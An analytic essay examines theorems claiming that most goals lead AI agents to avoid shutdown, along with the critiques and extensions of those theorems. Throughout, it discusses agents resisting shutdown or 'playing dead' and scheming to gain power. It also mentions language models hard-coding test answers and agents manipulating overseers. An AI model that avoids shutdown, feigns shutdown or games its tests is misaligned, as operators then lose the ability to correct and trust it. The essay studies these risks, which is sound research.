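The satisficer favours survival in two cases, favours death in none, and is indifferent in four. Turner and Tadepalli write in a caption that all four procedures they tabulate strictly favour survival in two thirds of the cases, but by their own figures the satisficer does so in one third. The theorem still holds, because the number of cases favouring survival is at least twice the number favouring death.

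What these procedures have in common is that they respond only to the utilities of the options and not to which option is which. If the ghost and the cherry trade utilities, they also trade probabilities. Suppose that death is more likely than survival under some utility function u, and let u′ be the same function after the ghost and the cherry have traded. Then

P(survival | u′) ≥ P(cherry | u′) = P(death | u) > P(survival | u) ≥ P(cherry | u) = P(death | u′).

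So survival is more likely than death under u′. The argument doesn't assume that the agent prefers higher utility, so it also applies to an agent that minimises utility. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version for every procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller. One such procedure is to draw a few options at random and take the best.

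The requirement about copies matters because having more options isn't enough. Suppose Pac-Man can choose certain death or either of two gambles, one with a 60% chance of the cherry and a 40% chance of the apple, and the other with the odds reversed. Two of the three options let him survive, but neither gamble is a copy of a certain outcome. If two of the three endings are worth 1 and the third is worth 0, a maximiser chooses death in two of the three possible cases. In those cases death is worth 1, while the better gamble is worth only 0.6.

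A procedure also falls outside the class if it has a built-in preference for particular options. The *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers, samples from the highest-utility part of a base distribution over the options. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilisers with a uniform base distribution. If the base distribution puts 99% of its weight on death and splits the rest evenly between the fruits, a quantiliser that samples from the top half chooses death at least 98% of the time under all six utility functions. Permuting the utilities doesn't change the base distribution, so this quantiliser isn't retargetable.

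The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the procedure picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice, so the values that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by five to one.

### What it means for a random chooser to "seek power"

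The word "seek" in the title "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" suggests a goal, but a procedure that picks an ending at random has none. It survives two times in three because two of the three endings involve survival. "Tend" refers to a count over parameter settings, which doesn't show how a procedure behaves under any one setting. For example, the maximiser whose utility function assigns the ghost a value of 10 dies every time.

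"Seek power" also has a special meaning here. The theorem compares a smaller set of outcomes with a larger one and doesn't involve POWER. Turner and Tadepalli call choosing from the larger set power-seeking because, intuitively, Pac-Man can do nothing once he is dead.

The formal condition is also broader than the word "retargetable" suggests, because it covers some procedures that nobody can steer. A procedure that picks death whatever the parameter, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", is not retargetable from death to survival. But a procedure that always picks the cherry meets the definition, because the definition restricts only parameters that favour death, and this procedure has none. The random chooser qualifies for the same reason.

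The random chooser picks an ending rather than a series of moves. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moved at random would probably meet a ghost before long. One that picks endings at random gets the apple one time in three only if it can reach the apple whenever the draw selects it. The theorem drops the assumption that the agent picks the best ending, but these examples still assume that it can bring about whichever ending it picks.

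### Choosing actions and choosing outcomes

The simplest learning procedure that Turner and Tadepalli analyse is a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly tries actions whose rewards are initially unknown. It has five actions (up, down, left, right and jump) and 100 trials. On most trials it takes the action that looks best so far, but with probability ε it tries one of the others at random. Each action always gives the same reward, so one try is enough to learn its value. If one action is better than the rest, the learner settles on it with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, which is about 92% when ε is 0.1.

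If down has the highest reward, the learner will probably settle on down. If the rewards of down and any other action are swapped, the learner will probably settle on that other action instead. There are four such swaps, so n is 4, and in every orbit the reward functions that favour some action other than down outnumber those that favour down by at least four to one. The learner may never try the best action, so it is not optimal, but the theorem still covers it.

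In this example the rewards are assigned to actions, which can reverse the conclusion about survival. Suppose the learner is at the top of a ladder and will die unless it climbs down at once. It still tends to choose an action other than down, so it tends to die. If the rewards are assigned to final outcomes instead, most reward functions make it best to climb down and stay alive. An argument from retargetability to self-preservation therefore has to specify that the procedure is retargetable over outcomes.

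### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's largest example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Points are rare, which makes the game hard for learning algorithms. They ask whether an agent tends to leave the first room. They describe their treatment as semi-formal and prove some parts of it in an appendix.

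One proof concerns an agent that can produce any reachable screen and maximises a reward for whichever screen is showing at step 1,000. Some of these screens can appear only if the agent has left the first room. If n is the number of such screens divided by the number of all the others, rounded down to a whole number, then reward functions that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by at least n to one. Turner and Tadepalli argue, without counting the screens, that n must be very large, because an agent that leaves can reach other rooms, scores and combinations of items.

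Most reward functions over screens would look like random noise to a person, so a second proof uses a more natural kind. These reward functions add a fixed weight for each item the agent holds at the end, with one weight for each of the four item types. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives n = 3. The proposition covers all real weights, but the proof establishes it only for positive ones.

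Both proofs are about agents that maximise reward. For agents that have to learn the game, the argument is less formal and depends on how well they explore. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, scored zero on the game in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key, which it needs to leave the first room. DQN would therefore never receive a reward for items, whatever the weights on them, and would stay in the first room under every permutation of those weights.

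Now suppose that a better learner can explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword, and that all the weights are positive and different. Turner and Tadepalli argue that it will stay in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword, and that swapping the two weights will then make it leave to fetch the sword. Their argument can be simplified, because they also say that this learner could finish with both items. With positive weights, the two together are worth more than the key alone, so a learner that reliably finds the best result would leave under all such weights. It therefore meets the definition without any swap.

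The restriction to positive weights also excludes the case in which every item is worth nothing. With no reward to learn from, a trained agent tends to stay in the first room because of its inductive bias, meaning the tendencies that its design and training method give it whatever the reward. Permuting the four weights doesn't change this tendency, because they are all equal. If the analysis allowed this reward function, no algorithm with such a bias would be retargetable, however well it explored.

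Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that is much better at exploring this game, to be even more retargetable. They speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another. For example, if the only reward is for being in the game's opening state, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If that reward moves to the end of the game, a weak algorithm will still fail to leave the opening state, but a strong enough one will learn to finish the game.

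On this view, weak agents don't seek power because they can't, and their good behaviour is no evidence of how stronger ones would behave. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because no agent could learn the complex actions needed to stay active against its designers' wishes.

### From training to agents that seek power

When the theorem is applied to training, the decision-maker is the training process, not the trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli describe retargetability as a property of the training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the policy. The trained agent could be as hard to retarget as the stubborn procedure. The theorem would compare the results of many possible training runs, each with a different reward function.

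Turner and Tadepalli need two more premises to extend the argument to real agents that seek power, and they label this part speculation. The first is that a highly capable trained agent may use its own model of the world to pursue goals it represents internally. The second is that different reward functions would train different goals into it, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change what they care about. If both are true, training may be retargetable towards outcomes that require power, and the theorem would then imply that advanced reinforcement learning produces power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function. They prove only this last inference. In their conclusion, they repeat the prediction as something their theory "suggests", without mentioning the two premises.

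They also state that their results do not prove that anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world, and they list three cases in which the results either don't apply or give no cause for concern. The first is an AI system that is aligned with human interests. For example, we might want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation. The second is a system whose decision-making isn't retargetable. The third is a system that is retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes, which they consider less worrying but also less useful.

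Some of the limits are technical. Turner and Tadepalli do not currently see how to apply the theorem to problems with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, although the theorem doesn't assume a finite environment. They conjecture that if a procedure approaches one that favours the larger set, then under mild conditions it will favour the larger set after finitely many steps. This would extend the result to methods that approach an optimal policy without reaching it.

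Thorstad, who criticises the original theorems, expects many of the same criticisms to apply to their extensions. The extension to retargetable decision-makers does weaken one objection from his 2024 paper, that it is a mistake to model advanced agents as solutions to simple reinforcement learning problems because such agents would learn complex internal processes. Theorem 3.6 makes no assumption about what goes on inside the trained agent. The speculative step still makes one, because it requires internal goals that vary with the reward function.

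Another of Thorstad's objections, which he calls *designer neutrality*, still applies. Like the earlier results, the theorem by itself doesn't account for the choices that designers actually make. Thorstad writes that the claim that choosing a good reward function is difficult needs a separate argument.

Definition 3.5 can include such information through its condition on which parameters the analysis allows. Suppose Pac-Man's designers would only use the two utility functions that give the ghost a 10. Both swaps then lead to utility functions that nobody would use, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a maximiser dies with either of the designers' functions. Apart from the restriction to positive weights in Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli's main examples allow every permutation of the parameter, including those that no designer would choose.

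## How does training by gradient descent differ from what the theorems assume?

The theorems take a reward function, or some other parameter, and describe what a decision procedure does with it. Gradient descent uses rewards to change an existing network. Anyone who uses the theorems to draw conclusions about trained systems therefore has to explain how training rewards lead to whatever the finished network acts on, and how likely training is to produce each possible result.

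### Reward as a signal

The best-known argument that a trained network need not pursue its training reward comes from Turner himself, in an essay of 2022. It concerns policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. After a network takes action a in situation s, such an algorithm changes the parameters in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely, and A measures how much better the result was than expected. Reward enters the formula only through A, where it determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages the action, and nothing in the formula makes reward the network's goal.

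In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press reinforces whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it still has no motive to press the button, because training reinforced computations about rubbish, not about the button.

Training selects for networks that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably reach an optimal policy, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

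In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post presenting his first paper. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He thought the retargetability paper treated reward functions more realistically, but by 2024 he was calling both papers irrelevant counting arguments.

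Turner's 2022 argument is narrower than these verdicts. He denied that trained agents will mainly want reward, but allowed that they will want something. He even relied on instrumental convergence. He said a robot that cares about tidying up would refuse to press the button, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about and leave more rubbish lying around. The same reasoning works for most other goals.

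So on this argument, the goal that an agent pursues need not match the reward function that designers write. We can then learn about an agent's goals by counting training rewards only if different rewards reliably produce different goals, a claim that Turner and Tadepalli labelled as speculation. And if a network has learned only habits that particular situations trigger, and no goals, the theorems about optimal policies don't describe it.

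Later work supports the premise that training falls short of its objective, but it doesn't always support Turner's optimism. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the shortfall into three errors. The network may be too limited to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample of the situations the network will meet, and the search for good parameters stops before it finds the best ones. A trained model satisfies its objective only if all three errors are zero, which never happens in practice. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers can't reliably train a system to accept control, and call for a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI.

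Their argument shows that trained models aren't optimal, but not that they pursue something other than reward. A chess program that sometimes loses isn't optimal, but it still plays to win. The retargetability theorem already allows for such imperfect agents.

Language models in 2025 often cheated to get high scores, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. This seemed to count against Turner, but he replied that finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He does now consider reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, when he pictured an agent that knew nothing about reward at the start of training. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can reinforce thoughts about it. Critics add that even a simple policy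 gradient method may produce a network that does its own planning. If that network plans towards reward, the assumption that the agent pursues its training reward would be roughly right.

### Equal counts and unequal chances

Suppose training does give a network a goal, and the network pursues it well. The theorems only count the possible goals, so we would still need to know how likely training is to produce each one before we could say what the network will probably do.

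The Pac-Man game with three endings shows how much it matters which utility functions training is likely to produce. Suppose death stands for shutdown, and the agent picks the ending with the highest utility. It dies under two of the six possible utility functions and survives under the other four. Now suppose training produces each of the first two functions with probability 0.45 and each of the other four with probability 0.025. The theorem still holds, because four functions favor survival and only two favor death. But the agent's chance of avoiding shutdown is 4 × 0.025, or 10%.

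Turner and Tadepalli don't give a version of their theorem for unequal probabilities, but their proof yields one. Each of the n permutations pairs every parameter that favours shutdown with a different parameter that favours survival. Suppose that, in every pair, training is at least c times as likely to produce the parameter that favours survival as the one that favours shutdown. Adding up the pairs gives

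P(avoiding shutdown) / P(shutdown) ≥ n × c

If all the parameters are equally likely, c is 1 and the ratio is n to one, as before. In the example, n is 2 and c is 0.025/0.45, or 1/18, so the odds are at least one to nine, which is the 10% above.

Shutdown can become the more likely result only if c is below 1/n, so a large n gives some protection against bias in training. If only one reward function in a million makes it best to die, as Turner and Tadepalli guess for the full game of Pac-Man, training would have to favour those functions by a factor of about a million to make dying as likely as surviving.

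Unequal probabilities can also make avoiding shutdown more likely than the count suggests. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for finished tasks and give it nothing for ending a session. This reward function favours staying on, at least while tasks remain. If the four utility functions that favour survival had probability 0.24 each and the other two had 0.02 each, the agent would avoid shutdown 96% of the time. We can't tell which way the bias runs without facts about designers, data and learning algorithms that the theorems leave out.

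### Could the agent easily have had other values?

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad rejects what he considers the most natural reading of the theorems. On that reading, if most rearrangements of an agent's values would make it resist shutdown, then an agent that accepts shutdown is a lucky exception, and we should expect many agents from similar training to resist. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so facts about rearranged values are "motivationally inert". They would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with those values, and we can't judge that from the model because it includes neither learning nor a training environment.

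In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of the four values rank a crime highest. This doesn't give him a 75% chance of having become a criminal either.

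Thorstad makes a similar point about the people who build the agent in his designer-neutrality objection. A result that ignores their choices shows at most that they should use some judgement. A stronger conclusion needs an argument that designers and environments could easily produce the harmful rearrangements. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. It treats an aversion to power as no more or less likely than an attraction to it, but concedes that real agents may have values that predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

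The usual reply is that good reward functions are very hard to specify. Thorstad himself describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can translate human intentions perfectly into a formal objective.

This shows that designers make mistakes, but their mistakes don't resemble random permutations. Someone who writes "visibly dry" instead of "dry" ends up with a reward function that agrees with the intended one in most situations. The reply supports the theorems' conclusion only if the likely mistakes favour staying on. That is plausible when designers forget about shutdown, as with the coding agent that gets no reward for ending a session, but less plausible when they train specifically for accepting shutdown. Thorstad adds that language models understand instructions well enough to make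 gross misreadings unlikely. However, a model may understand what people want and still not act on it.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how many states represent shutdown. Suppose we replace the terminal state ∅ with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the eight-state environment with a single reward of 1, four cases favoured a room and one favoured ∅. If Dreamland has a hundred states, the reward lies there in a hundred cases, so most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

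If we accept this result, designers could fix resistance to shutdown simply by offering their agents a Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the assumption that every permutation of rewards counts equally, which the original conclusion about shutdown depends on.

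### What overfitting shows about counting

AI safety researchers call arguments of this type counting arguments. The 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes them as arguments that, because a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys".

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a counting argument that the researcher Joe Carlsmith made about *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. Carlsmith reasoned that many different goals would lead a system to scheme and so earn high reward in training, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn it. By this argument, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

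Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network *overfits* if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything with new examples. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce overfitting.

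Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 problems, which leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions that fit the training data perfectly. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right is so small that Belrose and Pope found standard software couldn't compute it. A calculation using logarithms puts it below one in 10^180,000,000. Yet the trained network generalised to problems it hadn't seen.

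Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data, and that gradient descent avoids them. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to find such bad solutions. These networks got nearly all of the training examples right but did little better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, although many of the bad solutions lay close to the path it took.

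Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. Its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we treated every angle at which a falling die could come to rest as equally likely, we would expect it to stop on a corner, which it almost never does. Thorstad's Dreamland example raises the same difficulty for the theorems, because dividing shutdown into a hundred states makes shutdown lead to more states than avoiding it does.

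Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions is a mistake but argued for counting the settings of a network's parameters instead. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. He thinks a careful argument about scheming still works if we count this way. Turner objected that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to do the count, and Hubinger accepts this.

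In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, others asked what counting possibilities adds once we weight them by probability. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though there are countless wrong guesses. A defender of counting answered that we can multiply each count by its probability, and that under every reasonable weighting he could think of, most of the goals that fit the training data are still not the ones we want. Carlsmith replied separately that it may have been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had evidence, and that we can't learn much about scheming from evidence against overfitting.

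Belrose and Pope drew the comparison with overfitting in an argument about scheming, but it also applies to any argument that a trained system will probably seek power because optimal policies for most reward functions do. Training can favour a tiny minority of functions by a factor far larger than the million or so needed to overturn the count for Pac-Man. This doesn't show that training favours goals that accept shutdown. The addition network generalised to more addition problems, but a coding agent might not have a real chance to prevent a shutdown until after training has ended.

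### What would we permute in a language model?

The retargetability theorem needs a parameter to permute. This was easy to find in Pac-Man, where a utility function is a list of three numbers. Turner and Tadepalli don't analyse a language model, for which the parameter could be the rewards its developers use in reinforcement learning, the text it learns from, or the prompt its users write.

Rewards are the closest match, but developers don't usually write them as a list with one number per outcome. They may run tests on the model's code, or train a second network to score its answers. We can describe swapping the score for "the tests pass" with the score for "the session has ended", but a scoring network of limited size may be unable to represent the result of every such swap. The theorem requires each permuted parameter to be allowed by the analysis, so these limits could reduce n or leave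 no usable swap.

The starting point matters too. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and developers often penalise it for moving too far from what it learned. Belrose and Pope describe training with such a penalty as Bayesian inference, with the earlier model as the prior and reward as the evidence. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each outcome x would be proportional to

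p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where p₀ is the earlier model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the earlier model accepts shutdown with probability 0.998 and chooses each of two other outcomes with probability 0.001. Let the rewards again be 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six orders. With β = 2, shutdown is the most likely outcome under all six orders. With β = 1, it is the most likely under four, and with β = 0.5, under only two, the same number as for an agent that simply maximises reward. So whether this kind of training is retargetable away from shutdown depends on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the earlier model. The quantiliser has the same problem, because permuting the rewards does not change the base distribution.

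Permuting the training text makes less sense, because nearly all permutations of its words produce text that nobody would write. Counting outcomes across these permutations therefore can't teach us anything about models that learn from real text. Training is still retargetable through its data in a narrow sense. If we swapped "stop" and "continue" throughout the text, a network trained on the result would presumably use each word where it would otherwise have used the other.

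A prompt can redirect a language model without further training. A model that follows instructions well will fetch the cherry, fetch the apple or shut down, depending on the prompt. It is highly retargetable, and most of the instructions we could make by swapping these outcomes would keep it running. This is no cause for alarm, because the people in charge choose the instruction, and they need a model that they can retarget to shut down. The danger would come from a model that a prompt could not fully retarget, so that it kept pursuing its earlier instruction after someone told it to stop.

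### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the retargetability theorem to training. They accept that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward, and that its goal isn't drawn at random from all possible reward functions. So they look at the goals that training doesn't rule out.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" divides the states of the environment into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in the visited states are optimal. The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the set includes reward functions for reaching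 the coin and reward functions for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal amounts to a reward function, and that training draws it uniformly at random from the compatible set. They then place the agent in a new state. One action always leads to a terminal state that represents shutdown. The other actions lead to other new states, from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. No state has a negative reward.

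The proof relies on *recurrent* states, which the agent can keep revisiting. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to such a state, with no discount on a visit at the next step. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it is greater than 1 when γ is close enough to 1. By contrast, the agent receives the terminal state's reward only once.

If shutdown is best under some compatible goal, its reward must be at least V times that of the recurrent state, and so the larger of the two. If these rewards are swapped, the agent avoids shutdown, because the recurrent state now gives the larger reward V times over while shutdown gives the smaller one once. The new goal is still compatible because neither state appeared in training.

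If n recurrent states have V above 1, there are n such swaps. Theorem 3.6 then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown (again ignoring ties). Because training draws the goal uniformly, the agent avoids shutdown with at least that probability, which is 90% for nine such states.

Shutdown is much less likely to be optimal if the agent receives the terminal reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent in the shutdown state ∅ receives that state's reward at every step. Suppose there are three rooms one step away, the agent can stay in any of them, and all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then best with probability 1/4. If the agent instead receives the shutdown reward only once and γ is 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward, and the probability that shutdown is best falls to 1/4,000.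 In that case, much of the incentive to stay on comes from the rule that an agent stops collecting rewards after it shuts down.

The assumption that no reward is negative matters for the same reason. If every step gives the agent a negative reward and shutdown does not, the best policy is to shut down immediately. Adding the same number to every reward can change the best policy in Krakovna and Kramar's model, though it never does in Turner and colleagues'.

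The proof assumes that the agent can't get from the new states back to the training states. It also seems to need an unstated condition, that the agent couldn't get from the training states to the new ones. Suppose a coding agent could have reached some of the new states during training by disabling its off switch, but never did. A goal that places a very high reward on one of those states would have made disabling the switch the best action. That goal doesn't fit the agent's behaviour in training, so a swap that creates it leads outside the compatible set. The argument works if the agent couldn't reach the new states during training, as with the moved-coin levels in CoinRun.

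Krakovna and Kramar's result partly closes each gap. Their theorem applies to the goal the agent has learned, so the agent need not pursue its training reward, but it must still have a goal and pursue it optimally. The training record reflects what designers chose to reward, which partly answers the objection about designer neutrality, and it rules out goals that would have led to different behaviour in training. The parameter to permute is now the learned goal, which makes sense if the network has something like a goal that training could have set differently. Belrose and Pope doubt that it does, because they regard talk of an AI system's goals as a way of summarising its behaviour.

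The least plausible assumption is the uniform draw, which makes all goals that fit the data equally likely, however strange they are outside the data. The argument that networks should overfit relies on the same assumption about functions, and that assumption fails badly for the addition network.

CoinRun is also evidence that gradient descent does not draw goals uniformly at random. If goals were random beyond the training levels, agents would have behaved erratically when the coin moved. Instead, they ran reliably to the end of the level, which was not the intended goal but was a simple continuation of what they had done before. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that putting the coin in random positions in just a couple of percent of training levels was enough to make agents go for the coin, as intended. A uniform draw would not have predicted either result.

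Thorstad expects many of his remarks to apply to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem too, and his remark about rearranged values partly does. The training record rules out anyone who robbed old ladies at home. But if we drew uniformly from the people who have always helped old ladies at home, the person drawn would be as likely to rob them abroad as to help them.

But the result doesn't need a perfectly uniform draw. By the earlier calculation for unequal chances, avoiding shutdown is still the more likely outcome as long as no swap makes a goal more than n times less likely. Whether real training meets this weaker condition is an empirical question. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among their simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely those assumptions are to hold.

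### When the new situation is close to the old one

Krakovna and Kramar assume a complete break between training and the new situation. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) consider small changes instead. They start with an agent known to shut down and ask whether it, or a corresponding agent, will still shut down in a slightly different environment. They represent shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave.

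The first result covers policies that are close to optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the optimal value is expected to reach a safe state in fewer than N steps. Then, in a similar enough environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal is expected to reach one in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided it doesn't "play dead". Two environments are similar in this sense if their states offer similar rewards and lead to similar futures.

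An agent *plays dead* if it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe state but that it can leave again, as when a computer process looks closed but can restart itself. Adding such a state to the environment can be an arbitrarily small change by this measure of similarity, yet it can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does. So good behaviour in tests carries over to similar environments only if someone has ruled out these near-copies of shutdown.

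The second result doesn't need a reward function and can apply to language models. The policy is the model itself, the actions are the pieces of text it can produce, and each state combines a numerical representation of the model's input with other information about the situation. A small change in the input can change the output probabilities only by a limited amount. Gunter and colleagues use this to bound how much the probability of shutting down can fall when the inputs in use differ slightly from those in testing. The bound also depends on how quickly the model tends to shut down in the testing environment.

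Neither result contradicts Krakovna and Kramar's, because their agent faces states unconnected to anything it saw in training. If a coding agent has always let its operators close a session, it will probably still do so when they word the request a little differently. But its first chance to copy itself to another computer may be too different from anything in its tests for us to predict much from the stability results.

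Gunter and colleagues also assume that the agent starts out safe, and they don't explain how to make it safe. They mention a model from 2016 in which the shutdown state has a reward of zero and every other reward is negative. An optimal agent in that model shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but useless. Their own definition of safety covers agents that do some work before shutting down. It also counts an agent as safe if it resists a shutdown command for a while, or manipulates the people who decide whether to give one, as long as it eventually shuts down.

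## What follows if the theorems describe credible worlds?

Real training differs from the worlds of the theorems in what reward does, how well the agent chooses and how likely each goal is. But a model can teach us something about its target despite many differences. Sugden used Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model to work out how economists draw conclusions about the real world from an invented one.

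### Coins on a checkerboard

Anyone can run Schelling's model by hand. The player scatters dimes and pennies over an eight-by-eight grid, leaving some squares empty, and sets a rule for when a coin can stay where it is. For example, a coin can stay if at least a third of the coins on adjacent squares, including diagonals, are of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours can therefore stay when five are of the other kind. The player moves each coin that fails the rule to the nearest empty square where it would meet it, and continues until every coin meets the rule. The coins end up in sharply separated blocks. Sugden got the same result with a computer program.

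Schelling wanted to suggest that sharp racial segregation in American cities could arise among people who only dislike being heavily outnumbered, but this can't be deduced from his model. With all its assumptions written out, his result is that if people lived on a checkerboard, came in two colours, moved by the model's rule and so on, they would end up segregated. Sugden points out that this is a theorem and is not about any real city. The power-seeking theorems, taken by themselves, are not about any real AI system either.

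Sugden answers that we reason from the model to the real world by induction. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. But Cleveland's geography may be no more like Baltimore's than like a checkerboard's. Sugden argues that if real cities can serve as models of other real cities, imagined cities can too.

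On this view, the more easily we can see the model as a description of how the world could be, the more confident we can be in the inference. Sugden calls such a model "not so much an abstraction from reality as a parallel reality" and compares it to a realistic novel, in which nothing really happened but everyone behaves as such people would. If the plot needs a middle-aged Englishman, the author can call him Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich, since he must have some name, age and home. Calling him Duck Bill Platypus would make the novel less credible. Schelling's square grid is an arbitrary detail like Frank's age.

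A credible model must also be coherent. Its assumptions must fit together. If its agents reason brilliantly in one context and follow rough rules of thumb in another for no apparent reason, it has the same fault as a novel in which someone acts out of character. The assumptions must also fit what we know about real causes, as the mild preferences assigned to the coins fit psychological evidence and everyday experience. In 2009 Sugden compared this account with two others, one holding that models isolate the capacities of real causes and the other that they explore concepts. He maintained that the credible-worlds account captures significant aspects of scientific practice, even if many modellers think of their work as exploring concepts.

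### Three patterns of inference

Let R be a regularity, such as segregation, and F the factors that might cause it, such as mild preferences about neighbours. Sugden describes three patterns of inference that use the same statements in different roles.

| Statement | Explanation | Prediction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model world, F causes R | premise | premise | premise |
| F operates in the real world | premise | premise | conclusion |
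| R occurs in the real world | premise | conclusion | premise |
| In the real world, F causes R | conclusion | not used | not used |

No published work seems to apply these patterns to the power-seeking theorems, so this section extends Sugden's account, and the conclusions about AI here are not his.

For the theorems, R is that most agents avoid shutdown. F has three parts: agents steer towards outcomes they value, they can reach more outcomes by staying on than by shutting down, and nothing about the origin of their goals favours shutdown.

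All three patterns require F to cause R in the model world, which we can check by changing F. Sugden discusses a model by the economist George Akerlof in which nobody trades used cars if only the sellers know their quality, but people do trade if neither side knows. Changing F also changes R in the theorems. If shutdown leads to many states, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, most goals favour shutdown instead. And if the goals that favour shutdown are far more likely than the rest, most agents shut down, however many goals favour it.

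R is harder to observe here than in Schelling's case. A single checkerboard shows segregation, and so can a single city. But an agent with one fixed reward function either shuts down or doesn't, and the regularity appears only when we compare agents with different goals. So we would need to see a pattern across many systems to establish R, and one coding agent that stops its operators from closing a session isn't enough.

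That matters for explanation, which requires R to occur in the real world. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that no agent could yet learn to stay active against its designers' wishes, so there was nothing to explain. Sugden (2011), in *Explanations in search of observations*, describes this kind of modelling, in which the modeller starts with a credible world that contains some regularity and concludes that part of the real world may contain a similar one, which the model would then explain. His account fairly describes the theorems when they appeared. Experiments on shutdown have since begun to supply observations, but an explanation also requires evidence that F operates.

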